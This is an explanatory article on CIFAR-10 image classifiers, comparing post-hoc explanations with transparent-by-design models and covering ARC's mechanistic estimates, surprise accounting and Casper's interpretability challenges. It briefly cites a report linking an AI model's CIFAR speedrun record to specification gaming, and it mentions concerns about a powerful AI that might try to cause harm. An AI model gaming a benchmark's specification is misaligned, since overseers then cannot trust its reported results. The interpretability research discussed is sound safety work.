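# Transparent-by-design image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and how they compare with explaining standard networks

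## CIFAR-10, image classifiers and two ways to explain them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable values called weights or parameters. A training procedure sets the weights using labelled examples, and reading them afterwards seldom reveals why the network labelled a picture of a cat "cat". Some researchers train an ordinary network and then apply a separate method to explain its decisions. Others restrict the model's design from the start so that people can follow the computation that produces the label. CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, is one of the datasets on which researchers try both approaches.

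### The dataset

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton took them from a much larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. According to the University of California, Irvine (UCI) dataset archive, CIFAR-10 dates from 2009, has more reliable labels than the larger collection, and was originally used to evaluate generative models (models that produce images). It later became a benchmark for classification.

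*The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky's official page, gives the standard split of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class. The classes do not overlap. "Automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks.

Each image is a grid of 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. An image is therefore a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, 1,024 for each colour channel. This is so little detail that a cat's ear may be four pixels wide.

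Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is the share of the 10,000 test images for which the model's top choice matches the label. Random guessing gives 10%, and a model at 94% gets 600 images wrong. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) gives a typical standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points between training runs that differ only by chance, so a small gap between two models is weak evidence on its own that one is better. Accuracy also ignores everything except the top choice. A correct answer of "cat" counts the same whether it won narrowly or by a wide margin, and whether the model relied on the animal or the carpet.

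### How a convolutional network turns pixels into a class

The most obvious kind of network connects every pixel to every unit of the next layer. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) describes one with 21 hidden units and ten outputs. That network has 64,753 parameters and stays below 50% accuracy, even on its training images. One problem is that every unit has a separate weight for every pixel position, so what the network learns about an ear in the top left corner does not carry over to an ear three pixels further down.

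A convolutional network avoids this by applying the same small set of weights everywhere. The set is called a filter. A 3-by-3 filter covers a window of nine pixels, and since each pixel has three colour values, the filter needs 27 weights, plus one constant called the bias. At each position the network multiplies the 27 values under the window by the 27 weights, adds the products, and adds the bias:

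$$z_k(i,j) = b_k + \sum_{c=1}^{3}\sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1} w_k(c,u,v)\,x_c(i+u,\,j+v)$$

Here $x_c(i,j)$ is the value of colour channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and bias of filter number $k$, and $z_k(i,j)$ is that filter's response at that spot. Sliding the window over the whole image gives a new 32-by-32 grid, a map of where the filter responds. (A border of zeros around the image lets the window reach the edge pixels.)

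For example, a 3 × 3 filter applied to one colour channel, with values scaled from 0 to 1, might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. On a patch where every value is 0.5, the products cancel and the response is 0. On a patch with 0.2 in the left column and 0.8 in the right, the response is 3 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.8. The filter responds to vertical edges where the image changes from dark on the left to bright on the right.

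Next, ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, which is written $\max(0, z)$. Our filter outputs −1.8 for an edge that runs from bright to dark, and ReLU turns that into 0. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum of pixels.

Pooling then shrinks the maps. The common form, max-pooling, divides each map into 2-by-2 blocks and keeps only the largest value in each, so a 32-by-32 map becomes 16 by 16 and, after another round, 8 by 8. This preserves the information that an edge was present but loses some detail about exactly where it was.

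Each later layer repeats the procedure on the previous layer's maps, so its filters respond to combinations of features, such as two adjacent edges or, deeper in the network, a corner with fur beside it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that Zeiler and Fergus developed ways to visualise the filters of a large image network in 2014, and found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in the deeper ones.

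At the end, many networks average each remaining map into a single number and form ten weighted sums of these averages, one per class. These sums are called logits, and the network picks the class with the largest one. To get probabilities, the program raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. If a photograph of a tabby on grass gets a logit of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes, the probability of "cat" is about 66% and of "dog" about 24%.

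Training starts from random weights. The program computes whether raising or lowering each weight would increase the probability of the correct label, then adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this step, usually going through the 50,000 images many times.

### How soon reading the weights becomes hard

A first layer with 3 input channels and 16 filters, each 3 by 3, has 3 × 3 × 3 × 16 = 432 weights and 16 biases, or 448 parameters in all, which is few enough for a person to inspect. The filters can be displayed as 16 small coloured tiles, and some will look like edges or blobs of colour.

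If the next layer has 32 filters, it has 3 × 3 × 16 × 32 = 4,608 weights and 32 biases. That many weights are tedious to read, but the larger problem is that the layer's sixteen inputs are the responses of the sixteen earlier filters, not colours. Nobody can therefore print a second-layer filter as a picture, and a weight of 0.3 on input 11 means something only to a reader who already knows what input 11 responds to. ReLU adds a further difficulty because it sets some inputs to zero, and a weight has no effect on images where its input is zero.

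Real networks are much larger. Even Jordan's, which is deliberately small, has seven convolutional layers and 1.97 million parameters. Three of those layers take in 256 maps and output 256, so each has 589,824 weights.

### Yardsticks for accuracy

The ResNet family is the usual baseline among small networks, and later results can be compared against it. A ResNet, or residual network, is a convolutional network in which blocks of layers add their output to their input, which makes deep networks easier to train. In *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the 20-layer version averaged 91.56% accuracy over eight training runs, with a spread of 0.30 points. With half as many channels per layer it reached 88.21%, and with four times as many, 94.49%. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports 93.95% for the larger ResNet-18, adapted to 32-by-32 images.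 That accuracy was measured on 2,000 images held out for choosing the best point in training, not on the test set, so it is probably slightly too high.

The highest scores come from a different kind of system. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) trained a network of 7 billion parameters on a huge set of unlabelled images, froze it, and fitted only a linear classifier on top for CIFAR-10.

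| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 21 hidden units | 64,753 | below 50% | *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* |
| ResNet-20 | 269,722 | 91.56% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 1.97 million | 94.01% | Jordan |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 93.95% (selection set) | *ShiftGuard* |
| DINOv3 with linear classifier | 7 billion | 99.6% | Siméoni and colleagues |

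*Efficient Adaptive Ensembling for Image Classification* (Bruno, Moroni and Martinelli, 2022) reports a slightly higher accuracy, 99.612%. It uses two modest networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection and joins their features (the values each network computes just before its class scores) with one newly trained layer. That is a surprisingly large gain for one layer, since the paper's best single network of the same type reached 97.37% and an ordinary vote between two of them reached 97.54%. The DINOv3 comparison seems more reliable, because eight of its nine large pretrained networks score between 99.3% and 99.6%. Either way, the highest reported accuracy is about 99.6%, or some 40 mistakes in 10,000 images.

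Unlike a small network, these top systems first learned from vast numbers of other pictures, and they receive enlarged images, 512 by 512 pixels in the case of DINOv3. A transparent model should therefore be compared with the small networks, which reach 92% to 94%, if it learns from the 50,000 training images alone, and with the more accurate top systems if it is built on a large pretrained network.

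Accuracy also depends on training techniques. The most common is data augmentation, which adds flipped and shifted copies of the training images. Krizhevsky lists an early convolutional network with 82% accuracy without it and 89% with it. *Exploring the Hierarchical Reasoning Model for Small Natural-Image Classification Without Augmentation* (2025) reports 77.22% for a plain small convolutional network. A transparent model that reaches 80% without augmentation may therefore be closer to standard networks than it looks.

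Training at this scale takes little compute. Jordan's method reaches 94% accuracy in 3.29 seconds on one graphics processor, and an AI model has since cut the time to 1.83 seconds, according to Fulcrum's *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* (2026).

### One cat, explained after training or by design

Barez and colleagues use "interpretability" for the whole effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the part that studies what each component of a network computes and how the components combine to produce behaviour. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it.

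A post-hoc explanation is an account of a classifier's decision that a separate method produces after training. In the earlier example of the tabby on grass, a ResNet-20 could have produced the logits of 4 for cat and 3 for dog. One simple method covers an 8-by-8 block of the image with grey, runs the network again, and records how far the cat logit falls. It might fall by 1.5 with the face covered and by 0.1 with a corner of the grass covered. After sixteen such runs, the researcher can colour each block by its drop to get an attribution map, a picture of how much each region contributed to the decision according to the method. This works on any classifier and doesn't reduce its accuracy. But the ResNet never computed the map, and it wasn't trained on images with grey squares, so part of each drop may be a reaction to the square itself.

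Now suppose the classifier instead cuts the image into the same sixteen blocks, computes a cat score from each block alone, and adds the scores as its last step. For the tabby, the block with the left ear contributes 1.6, the right ear 1.1, the muzzle 0.9 and the remaining thirteen blocks 0.4 in total. The sum, 4, is the logit. Because the model itself uses these scores to compute the logit, nobody has to estimate them afterwards. A model is transparent by design when its own computation serves as the explanation. Researchers also call such models "inherently interpretable" or "white-box".

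Access to a model's numbers does not make it transparent in this sense. Anyone with the ResNet's weights can write out every multiplication that led to "cat", but the result, though complete and exact, would be useless to a human reader. Transparency by design also comes in degrees. The block model shows that the left ear contributed 1.6 but not why that block scored 1.6, and if a neural network produces the block scores, each score has the same problem on a smaller scale. Restricting a model in this way may also reduce its accuracy. For example, when a model adds up separate block scores, the total cannot depend on whether the ears sit above the muzzle.

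Both accounts of the tabby are local explanations, which cover one decision on one image. A global explanation covers how the model behaves on every input. The simplest classifier that has one is a purely linear model, which multiplies each of the 3,072 pixel values by a fixed weight for each class and adds up the results. Its 30,730 parameters form ten weight pictures, which determine every decision the model makes. Anyone with a global explanation can work out the local one for an image by applying it to that image. The reverse does not hold, because a reader with attribution maps for all 10,000 test images may still be unable to predict how the model will classify a new one.

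An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. An unfaithful explanation can easily convince people, because they judge it by how they would have recognised the object themselves. Sharkey and colleagues cite research on image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. If a model relies on the fingers, a map that highlights the fish would be wrong but look more convincing than one that correctly highlights the fingers. Researchers can test an explanation by changing the feature it identifies and checking whether the model's output changes as the explanation predicts.

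A map made by covering one region of the image at a time can mislead even when every number in it is correct. Suppose that, deep in the network, the responses to the tabby's two ears fall into the same pooling block, with values of 1.8 and 1.7. Max-pooling keeps the 1.8. Covering the ear with the stronger response lowers the pooled value only to 1.7, and covering the other ear doesn't change it. The map would therefore give the ears almost no credit, although covering both together could overturn the decision.

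## What it means to understand a classifier fully

People call a classifier "interpretable" for at least four reasons, and some can apply to a model without the others. An explanation may be exact, so that anyone who follows it always gets the model's output. It may be complete, or global. It may be short enough for a person to use. And its parts may be meaningful, so that a person can say what each one stands for, such as an ear or a patch of sky.

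A decision tree can meet some of these requirements without meeting others. It classifies an image through a series of yes/no questions, with each answer leading to another question or to a label. A tree for CIFAR-10 with four questions on every path has 15 questions and 16 endpoints, and it fits on an index card. It is exact, because the tree is the model, and it covers every possible image. Whether it is meaningful depends on the questions. "Is the top of the picture mostly blue?" has an obvious connection with airplanes and ships, while "Is the green value at row 19, column 7 above 112?" uses words everybody understands but has no such connection.

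A decision tree with 20 questions on every path has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 questions in total, which would fill about 21,000 pages at 50 to a page. It is as exact and complete as a small one, and a reader who wants to know why it labelled one photograph "cat" still needs only 20 questions. But nobody can read the whole tree, and classifiers made of millions of logic gates are also too large to read in full.

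A nearest-neighbour classifier stores all 50,000 training images. For a new image $x$, it computes the distance to every stored image $y$ and copies the label of the closest:

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{3072}(x_i-y_i)^2}$$

The nearest-neighbour rule fits in one sentence, and the evidence for each decision is a photograph anyone can look at. But the rule needs all the stored images, which contain 153.6 million numbers, and no person could work out by eye which stored image is closest to a new one. The photograph is also less informative than it looks, because the distance counts every pixel equally, so the nearest neighbour of a cat on grass may be a frog on grass.

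| Explanation | Exact | Complete | Short | Meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree | yes | yes | yes | depends on the questions |
| Tree with a million questions | yes | yes | for one image at a time | depends on the questions |
| Nearest-neighbour rule with its stored images | yes | yes | the rule, not the images | partly |
| The 269,722 parameters of a ResNet-20 | yes | yes | no | no |
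| Map made by covering blocks of one image | no | no | yes | yes |

### Understanding one decision or the whole program

Completeness matters most to people who have to trust a model on inputs they have not seen. Filan (2020), in *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*, wants developers to be able to determine, before deploying a powerful AI system, whether it could cause human extinction and might try to. Watching the system in use would reveal this too late. Tests before deployment cover only situations that developers can simulate, and the world may change in response to the system.

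A commenter on the post contrasted this "mechanistic" transparency, which concerns a program's internal structure and its behaviour on arbitrary inputs, with the usual meaning of interpretability, which is closer to a local explanation. The commenter counted a small decision tree and the quicksort algorithm as mechanistically transparent. The commenter considered a large decision tree, a person who shows their work in an exam, and a nearest-neighbour classifier with only two input numbers interpretable but not necessarily mechanistically transparent. The last example seems debatable, since a person could draw all the classifier's decisions as a coloured map. Filan agreed with the description of the mechanistic approach and broadly with how the commenter classified the examples, but thought that "interpretable" has very little specific meaning.

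The commenter then asked which kind of transparency is better for finding mistakes, and imagined two chess players. One is a human who explains a queen move by saying they wanted to be more aggressive. The other is a program that reports examining 918,912 moves and countermoves and choosing the move with the smallest possible loss under its scoring rule. Filan answered that the human's account is better for finding chess mistakes. The program's account is less likely to be made up after the fact, and it reveals a flaw in the method, that the program doesn't look far enough ahead.

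### An explanation as an estimate of accuracy

These distinctions give no way to measure how much someone understands, but researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on AI safety, have proposed one. In their post introducing *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, they treat an explanation of a model as a "mechanistic estimate" of its loss, the quantity that training reduces. In their examples, they estimate accuracy, which is closely related to loss.

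Researchers usually estimate a model's accuracy by sampling: they measure it on test images and assume it will hold for similar images. This requires no understanding of how the model works. A mechanistic estimate instead deduces the accuracy from the model's structure. It can be very crude, such as guessing without examining any weights that a ten-class model will be right 10% of the time, which is 84 percentage points too low for Jordan's small network. The closer the estimate gets for a given amount of work, the more of the model's success it accounts for.

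A researcher at ARC concedes that the organisation has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The researcher's example asks whether whole numbers up to 2³⁰ more often have an even or an odd count of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 random numbers and finds 520 even counts and 480 odd. Extrapolating from this sample gives a 4% surplus of even counts across all the numbers. A mechanistic estimator might instead assume that even and odd counts are equally common and that one number's result reveals nothing about another's. The 1,000 checks then change the estimate only for the numbers checked, so the estimated surplus is 40 in about a billion. Somebody has to identify any pattern in the numbers before the estimate may use it.

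ARC judges estimates in two ways, and the simpler one compares an estimate's error with the computation it uses. When a model's true accuracy is $p$ and a researcher samples $N$ random inputs, the mean squared error of the measured accuracy is $p(1-p)/N$. For $p = 0.94$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the typical error is about 0.24 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that uses as much computation as those 10,000 runs should be at least as accurate. One estimate may be close by luck, so a fair comparison averages over many models. ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduced the conjecture that this is always possible, called the "matching sampling principle". The conjecture allows the estimator some advice about the model's structure.

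### Counting surprise in bits

The other way, surprise accounting, provides a definition of full understanding. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so correctly calling one fair coin toss is worth one bit and calling ten in a row is worth ten. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* adds up two amounts:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

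The surprise of the explanation counts the facts about the model that the explanation relies on and that could have been different. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who knows those facts.

ARC's example is a random-looking circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE on all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all coming up heads, which is 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, reduces the surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND adds 1 bit, for a total of about 107.25 bits.

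The NOT gates in the top half of the circuit follow the same layout as those in the bottom half, except in the first layer, where they are exactly opposite. Recording this takes 15 more bits and, on its own, only reduces the total to 107.17. Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR, and recording that pattern takes 7 more bits. Together, the two patterns imply that the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. "Something or its opposite" is always true, so no surprise remains, and the total is 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 bits.

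ARC judges whether a better explanation might exist by comparing the explanation's total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. Choosing one of 1,024 equally likely options takes ten bits of selection. If the explanation has about as many bits of surprise as training applied bits of selection to the model, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, and ARC calls the understanding full. By this standard, even a lookup table can be an adequate explanation, for example of a network that has memorised unrelated facts, if no other explanation has less total surprise.

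The number of bits depends on which other models were possible. The OR gate takes 1 bit to specify only because the example allows just two gates, AND and OR, and that choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Ten parameters and about 40 bits

The smallest network that ARC analyses in detail receives two numbers, first $x_0$ and then $x_1$, and has to give the position of the second-largest. With two numbers, that is simply the smaller one. The network is recurrent, which means that it takes in the numbers one at a time and updates a set of hidden values with the same weights at each step. This one has two hidden values, $h$. Two weights bring in each new number, four carry over the old hidden values, and four turn the final hidden values into two logits:

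$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hi}x_0),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_1+W^{hi}x_1),\qquad \text{logits}=W^{oh}h_2$$

The analysis led ARC to a hand-built version that never makes a mistake, and this version is easier to follow:

$$W^{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}+1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&+1\\+1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}+1&-1\\-1&+1\end{pmatrix}$$

Take $x_0=3$ and $x_1=1$. The first step gives (3, −3), which ReLU turns into (3, 0). The second step gives (−3 + 1, 3 − 1) = (−2, 2), which becomes (0, 2). The logits are −2 for position 0 and 2 for position 1, so the network picks position 1, which holds the smaller number. For any two inputs, the final hidden values are $\max(0, x_1-x_0)$ and $\max(0, x_0-x_1)$, so the hand-built network subtracts one number from the other.

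The trained network has the same pattern of signs once ARC rescales its hidden values, which doesn't change its output, but its weights are less tidy. Let $\Delta$ be the logit for position 1 minus the logit for position 0. It should be positive when $x_0>x_1$ and negative when $x_1>x_0$. Every pair of inputs is a point in a plane, and ReLU divides this plane into six wedges that meet at the origin. Inside each wedge, the network computes

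$$\Delta = a_0x_0-a_1x_1$$

with positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ that differ from wedge to wedge. In four wedges, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger to prove that every answer is right. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 1 in 2,048. The network's dividing line is therefore tilted very slightly away from the true line $x_0=x_1$, by half of 1/2¹¹ radians on each side of the origin. ARC draws the inputs from a bell curve, which makes every direction from the origin equally likely, so the share of wrong answers is

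$$\frac{2\times\tfrac12\times 2^{-11}}{2\pi}=\frac{1}{2\pi\times 2^{11}}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This is very close to the error rate ARC measured. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

For the surprise count, ARC lists every fact about the weights that the argument used:

- The signs of all ten parameters cost 10 bits, and checking whether each of the four weights in $W^{hh}$ is above or below 1 in size costs another 4.
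- Checking which coefficient is larger in four wedges costs 4 bits.
- Finding the coefficients equal to 1 part in 2¹¹ in two wedges costs 2 × 11 = 22 bits.

The total is 40 bits. Rescaling and algebra add nothing because they would work for any weights, and almost no surprise remains because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the selection that training applied, since training probably had to make those coefficients almost equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. The match is the weakest step because it is only plausible, and the selection has not been measured.

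### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network takes three numbers, has four hidden values and 32 parameters, and reaches 98.5% accuracy. Going through it wedge by wedge would take too much computation, so ARC used approximate symmetries between parts of the network to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this model, but is less sure of this than it is for the ten-parameter model.

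ARC does not understand the 432-parameter model, which takes ten numbers, has 16 hidden values and is right 95.3% of the time, but it has made some progress. One hidden value approximately stores the largest number before the latest one. Another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. Three more combine these to store the maximum of all the numbers so far, or of all but one, minus the latest number. Maxima that leave out one number are useful because removing a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden values that reaches 99% accuracy.

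Most of the trained network's other 11 hidden values depend on many others at once, and ARC could not match most of the network's hidden values to those of the hand-built one. The approximations also get worse as the analysis moves to more complicated hidden values. A better program for the same task would not explain the trained network, which is wrong on 4.7% of inputs for reasons that nobody has worked out. *Challenge: know everything that the best go bot knows about go* sets a similar standard for a program that plays Go. A person who understands the bot should be able to write a new program that plays just like it, without copying all its numbers.

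The recurrent network is much harder to understand than a convolutional first layer with about as many weights, because it applies its weights ten times in a row, with a ReLU after each step. The number of linear pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps, and ARC's method for the ten-parameter network requires checking every piece.

Size alone does not make a network hard to analyse. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies fully connected networks with random, untrained weights. One of the main test cases has four hidden layers of 256 units, with 327,680 weights in total, more than a ResNet-20. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and computes, layer by layer, the average of each unit, how the units vary together, and corrections for departures from a bell curve, all without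 running the network. On these networks it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions of the method did worse than sampling.

Random weights contain no learned structure, so a few statistics per layer describe them well. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, specific departures from the bell curve can become much more important in a trained network, and the method does not track them. The method would also need adapting for photographs, because no formula describes how their pixels are distributed. Even a perfect estimate might contain nothing that a person would recognise as an ear. ARC accepts this and describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not as "interpretability".

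### Recovering a hidden rule from a digit classifier

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set a test much closer to image classification. He suspected that researchers succeed at explaining networks partly because they choose networks and tasks that suit their methods. So he invented a secret rule that labels each image in MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, as 0 or 1, with about half the images in each class. He trained a small convolutional network to 95.58% test accuracy on these labels, then published the network without them. The challenge was to recover the rule by studying the network. He also said that the rule fits in one sentence, and gave out one picture, of a handwritten 1, as a hint.

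Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it. They started at the last layer before the output, which has 200 units, and found the two directions in which the units' responses varied most. Plotted along these directions, the images formed a V, with those the network labelled 0 at the corner and those it labelled 1 along the two arms. They then generated pictures that made individual units respond strongly. The pictures for one arm's units looked like a 1, and those for the other arm's units looked like a 1 with black and white swapped. The hint picture landed at the far end of one arm, and its negative matched the direction of the other.

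They concluded that the network labels an image 1 if it is very similar or very dissimilar to the hint picture, and 0 if it falls in between. To measure similarity, they subtracted 0.5 from each pixel of the hint picture $c$, multiplied the results by the matching pixels of the image $x$, and added the products. This rule matched 96.2% of the network's labels.

Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, confirmed the answer. His own rule used the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between matching pixels. The two versions are nearly the same. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each pixel of the hint picture is pure black or pure white, then

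$$\sum_i|x_i-c_i|=\sum_i c_i-2\sum_i x_i\,(c_i-0.5)$$

so a high similarity score corresponds exactly to a small distance, and a middle band of one is a middle band of the other.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also intervened on the network, because agreement with the labels would not prove that it works this way inside. They had sorted the 200 units into 48 that respond to 1-like images, 31 that respond to the negative, and 121 that do nothing useful. When they held the 31 units at their lowest observed response, the network's labels for images resembling the negative fell to chance, while holding down the 48 barely affected them. The reverse was true for images resembling the hint picture. An earlier attempt that set responses to zero had misled them, because the resting level of the 31 units is below zero and zeroing them pushed almost every image into class 1.

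The strictest test, causal scrubbing, replaces each unit's response to an image with its response to a different image, chosen so that the replacement should make no difference if the explanation is right. Replacing all 200 units' responses left 93% to 94% of the network's labels unchanged, as long as the substitute images were close enough in similarity score.

The explanation is short, meaningful and complete, but not exact. Its output differs from the network's on 3.8% of images, and it does not predict which images the network gets wrong. It also begins at the 200-unit layer, so it does not cover how the convolutional layers turn pixels into that layer's responses. The hint may also have made the task easier. Casper regretted giving it because one person used it to find the rule just by playing with the network, though he is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded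 without it.

In a companion challenge, Casper trained a small transformer to sort pairs of whole numbers into two classes by a rule several lines long. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network produced its labels but argued that nobody could practically recover the rule from it. The network seemed to fill in each label from nearby examples rather than apply anything like the original rule. Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk", and took the result as a reason to expect little from attempts to understand larger networks thoroughly. If a network does work this way, its shortest faithful explanation may be almost as long as its training data.

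### Whether the standard is too strict

A critic of full understanding replied under Filan's post that, despite years of training in computer science, they did not understand how a laptop works at this level. People designed laptops to be understandable and have written good teaching materials for them, and neural networks have neither advantage. The critic also estimated that researchers had spent about ten person-years trying to understand one image classifier, or $2.5 million at $250,000 a year, while training such a network cost about $50. By this estimate, understanding cost about 50,000 times as much as training, although later efforts should be cheaper.

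Filan replied that no single person has to understand everything. Laptop companies understand their laptops well enough, because different people understand different subsystems and how these combine, and they can treat small faults as random errors. He also thought nobody knows how hard the task is for neural networks, because so few people have tried.

ARC agrees that the standard is too strict if it requires mathematical proof. Researchers have proved accuracy guarantees for small networks, but ARC considers this unworkable for large ones. A proof has to allow for the worst case in every interaction between parts of a network, including interactions that hardly matter, and the guarantee weakens as these allowances add up. ARC instead makes estimates by assuming that no further structure exists until someone points it out. Mathematicians reason the same way when they expect a tenth of the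 digits of π to be zeros, which nobody has proved. Any such estimate may turn out to be wrong.

Matching the efficiency of sampling is also an easier goal than full understanding, and it would be useful for rare failures. A test set of 10,000 images will almost certainly miss an error that occurs once in a million images. On random networks, Wu and colleagues estimated the probability of events 100 times rarer than sampling could detect with similar compute, with a typical error below 30%. But for the 432-parameter network, ARC would regard even matching sampling as a major breakthrough. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's returning executive director puts the chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. The director thinks it very likely that good explanations of trained networks exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is about as easy as training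 the networks.

Image recognition may be an especially hard case. Filan thought that planning was much more likely than image recognition to involve crisp algorithms that someone could write down. He hoped that developers could instead push networks towards transparency during training, with little loss of performance, and pointed to a method that trains networks so that small decision trees can imitate them. His critic looked up the method's results. On the task closest to normal uses of neural networks, recognising certain consonants in recorded speech, the network scored about 0.95 and the decision tree about 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

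## Why CIFAR-10 is used as a test, and the objections

Researchers who build transparent classifiers keep returning to CIFAR-10, although image recognition may be a hard place to look for full understanding. Four claims support its use. Simple models nearly solve MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, but not CIFAR-10. Training takes little compute, so researchers can try many designs. People can do the task, so researchers can compare a model's reasons with a person's. Success on CIFAR-10 would also be evidence about larger models. The first two claims hold up well, and the other two need qualifying.

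### Harder than digits and cheap to repeat

MNIST is too easy a test to separate good designs from bad ones. A linear model gets about 90% of digits right, and LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, gets about 99%. On CIFAR-10, LeNet reaches only 80.86% (Ho-Phuoc, 2018, *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*).

Some simple methods also reach fairly high accuracy on CIFAR-10. In 2011 the best accuracy was about 80%, according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's blog post *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011). The method that achieved this sorted small image patches into 4,000 clusters and described each photograph by how closely its patches matched the cluster centres. It reached 77% with 1,600 clusters, and 74% when randomly chosen training patches replaced the cluster centres. A transparent model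 at 75% is therefore only about as accurate as a method that uses random patches. The informative range is from about 75% to the 92% to 94% that small standard networks reach, and developers of rule-based classifiers use this range to track their progress.

The claim that CIFAR-10 takes little compute is the easiest to accept. *Do we train on test data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2019) attributes the dataset's popularity to its small images and manageable size, which make training fast. Jordan's network, described earlier, trains in seconds. A researcher can therefore train the same design many times and check whether an explanation applies to the design in general or only to one training run.

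### How well people do

Karpathy wrote a short program that showed him one image at a time and recorded his choice of class. He got about 94% right on 400 images. With so few images, chance could move that figure by about two points either way.

He blamed some of his mistakes on images that were "really unfair". The bird class includes large and small species at every angle and magnification. Cats and dogs appear in many poses, and sometimes only the head or one side of the body is visible. He also looked up the closest training images in several ways and concluded that the training set is too small to contain examples of everything in the test set.

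Ho-Phuoc ran a much larger study, in which sixty students each labelled 1,000 test images, so six people saw every image. Their average accuracy was 93.91%, very close to Karpathy's. The average for the best student in each of the ten groups was 95.78%. All six people were right on 7,929 images and wrong on 29.

The best network in that study reached 96.96%, but it made different mistakes from people. It did better than people on the images they found hard, yet it got about 108 (1.36%) of the 7,929 easy images wrong, which was over a third of all its mistakes. When Ho-Phuoc added random noise to the pixels, the network's accuracy fell to 60.90%, while one person who tried 1,000 of the noisy images got 90.10%. The comparison is a little unfair because the network had not trained on noisy images. Still, similar accuracy on clean images does not imply that networks and people recognise them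 in similar ways.

Human accuracy also depends on how carefully people work. *LARP* (2025) reports that in CIFAR-10N, a set of crowdsourced labels, the first label submitted for each image is wrong 17.23% of the time. Those workers were therefore about 83% accurate, compared with the usual figure of 94% for people who make an effort.

The most detailed human data come from Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They collected 511,400 judgments from 2,571 people, about 51 for each test image, and called the resulting dataset CIFAR-10H. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because it was small enough to cover completely, and partly because its low resolution and borderline images make people disagree. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) points out that CIFAR-10H used several controls to keep human error low, such as removing people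 who failed attention checks. Excluding them probably made little difference, since Peterson and colleagues removed only 14.

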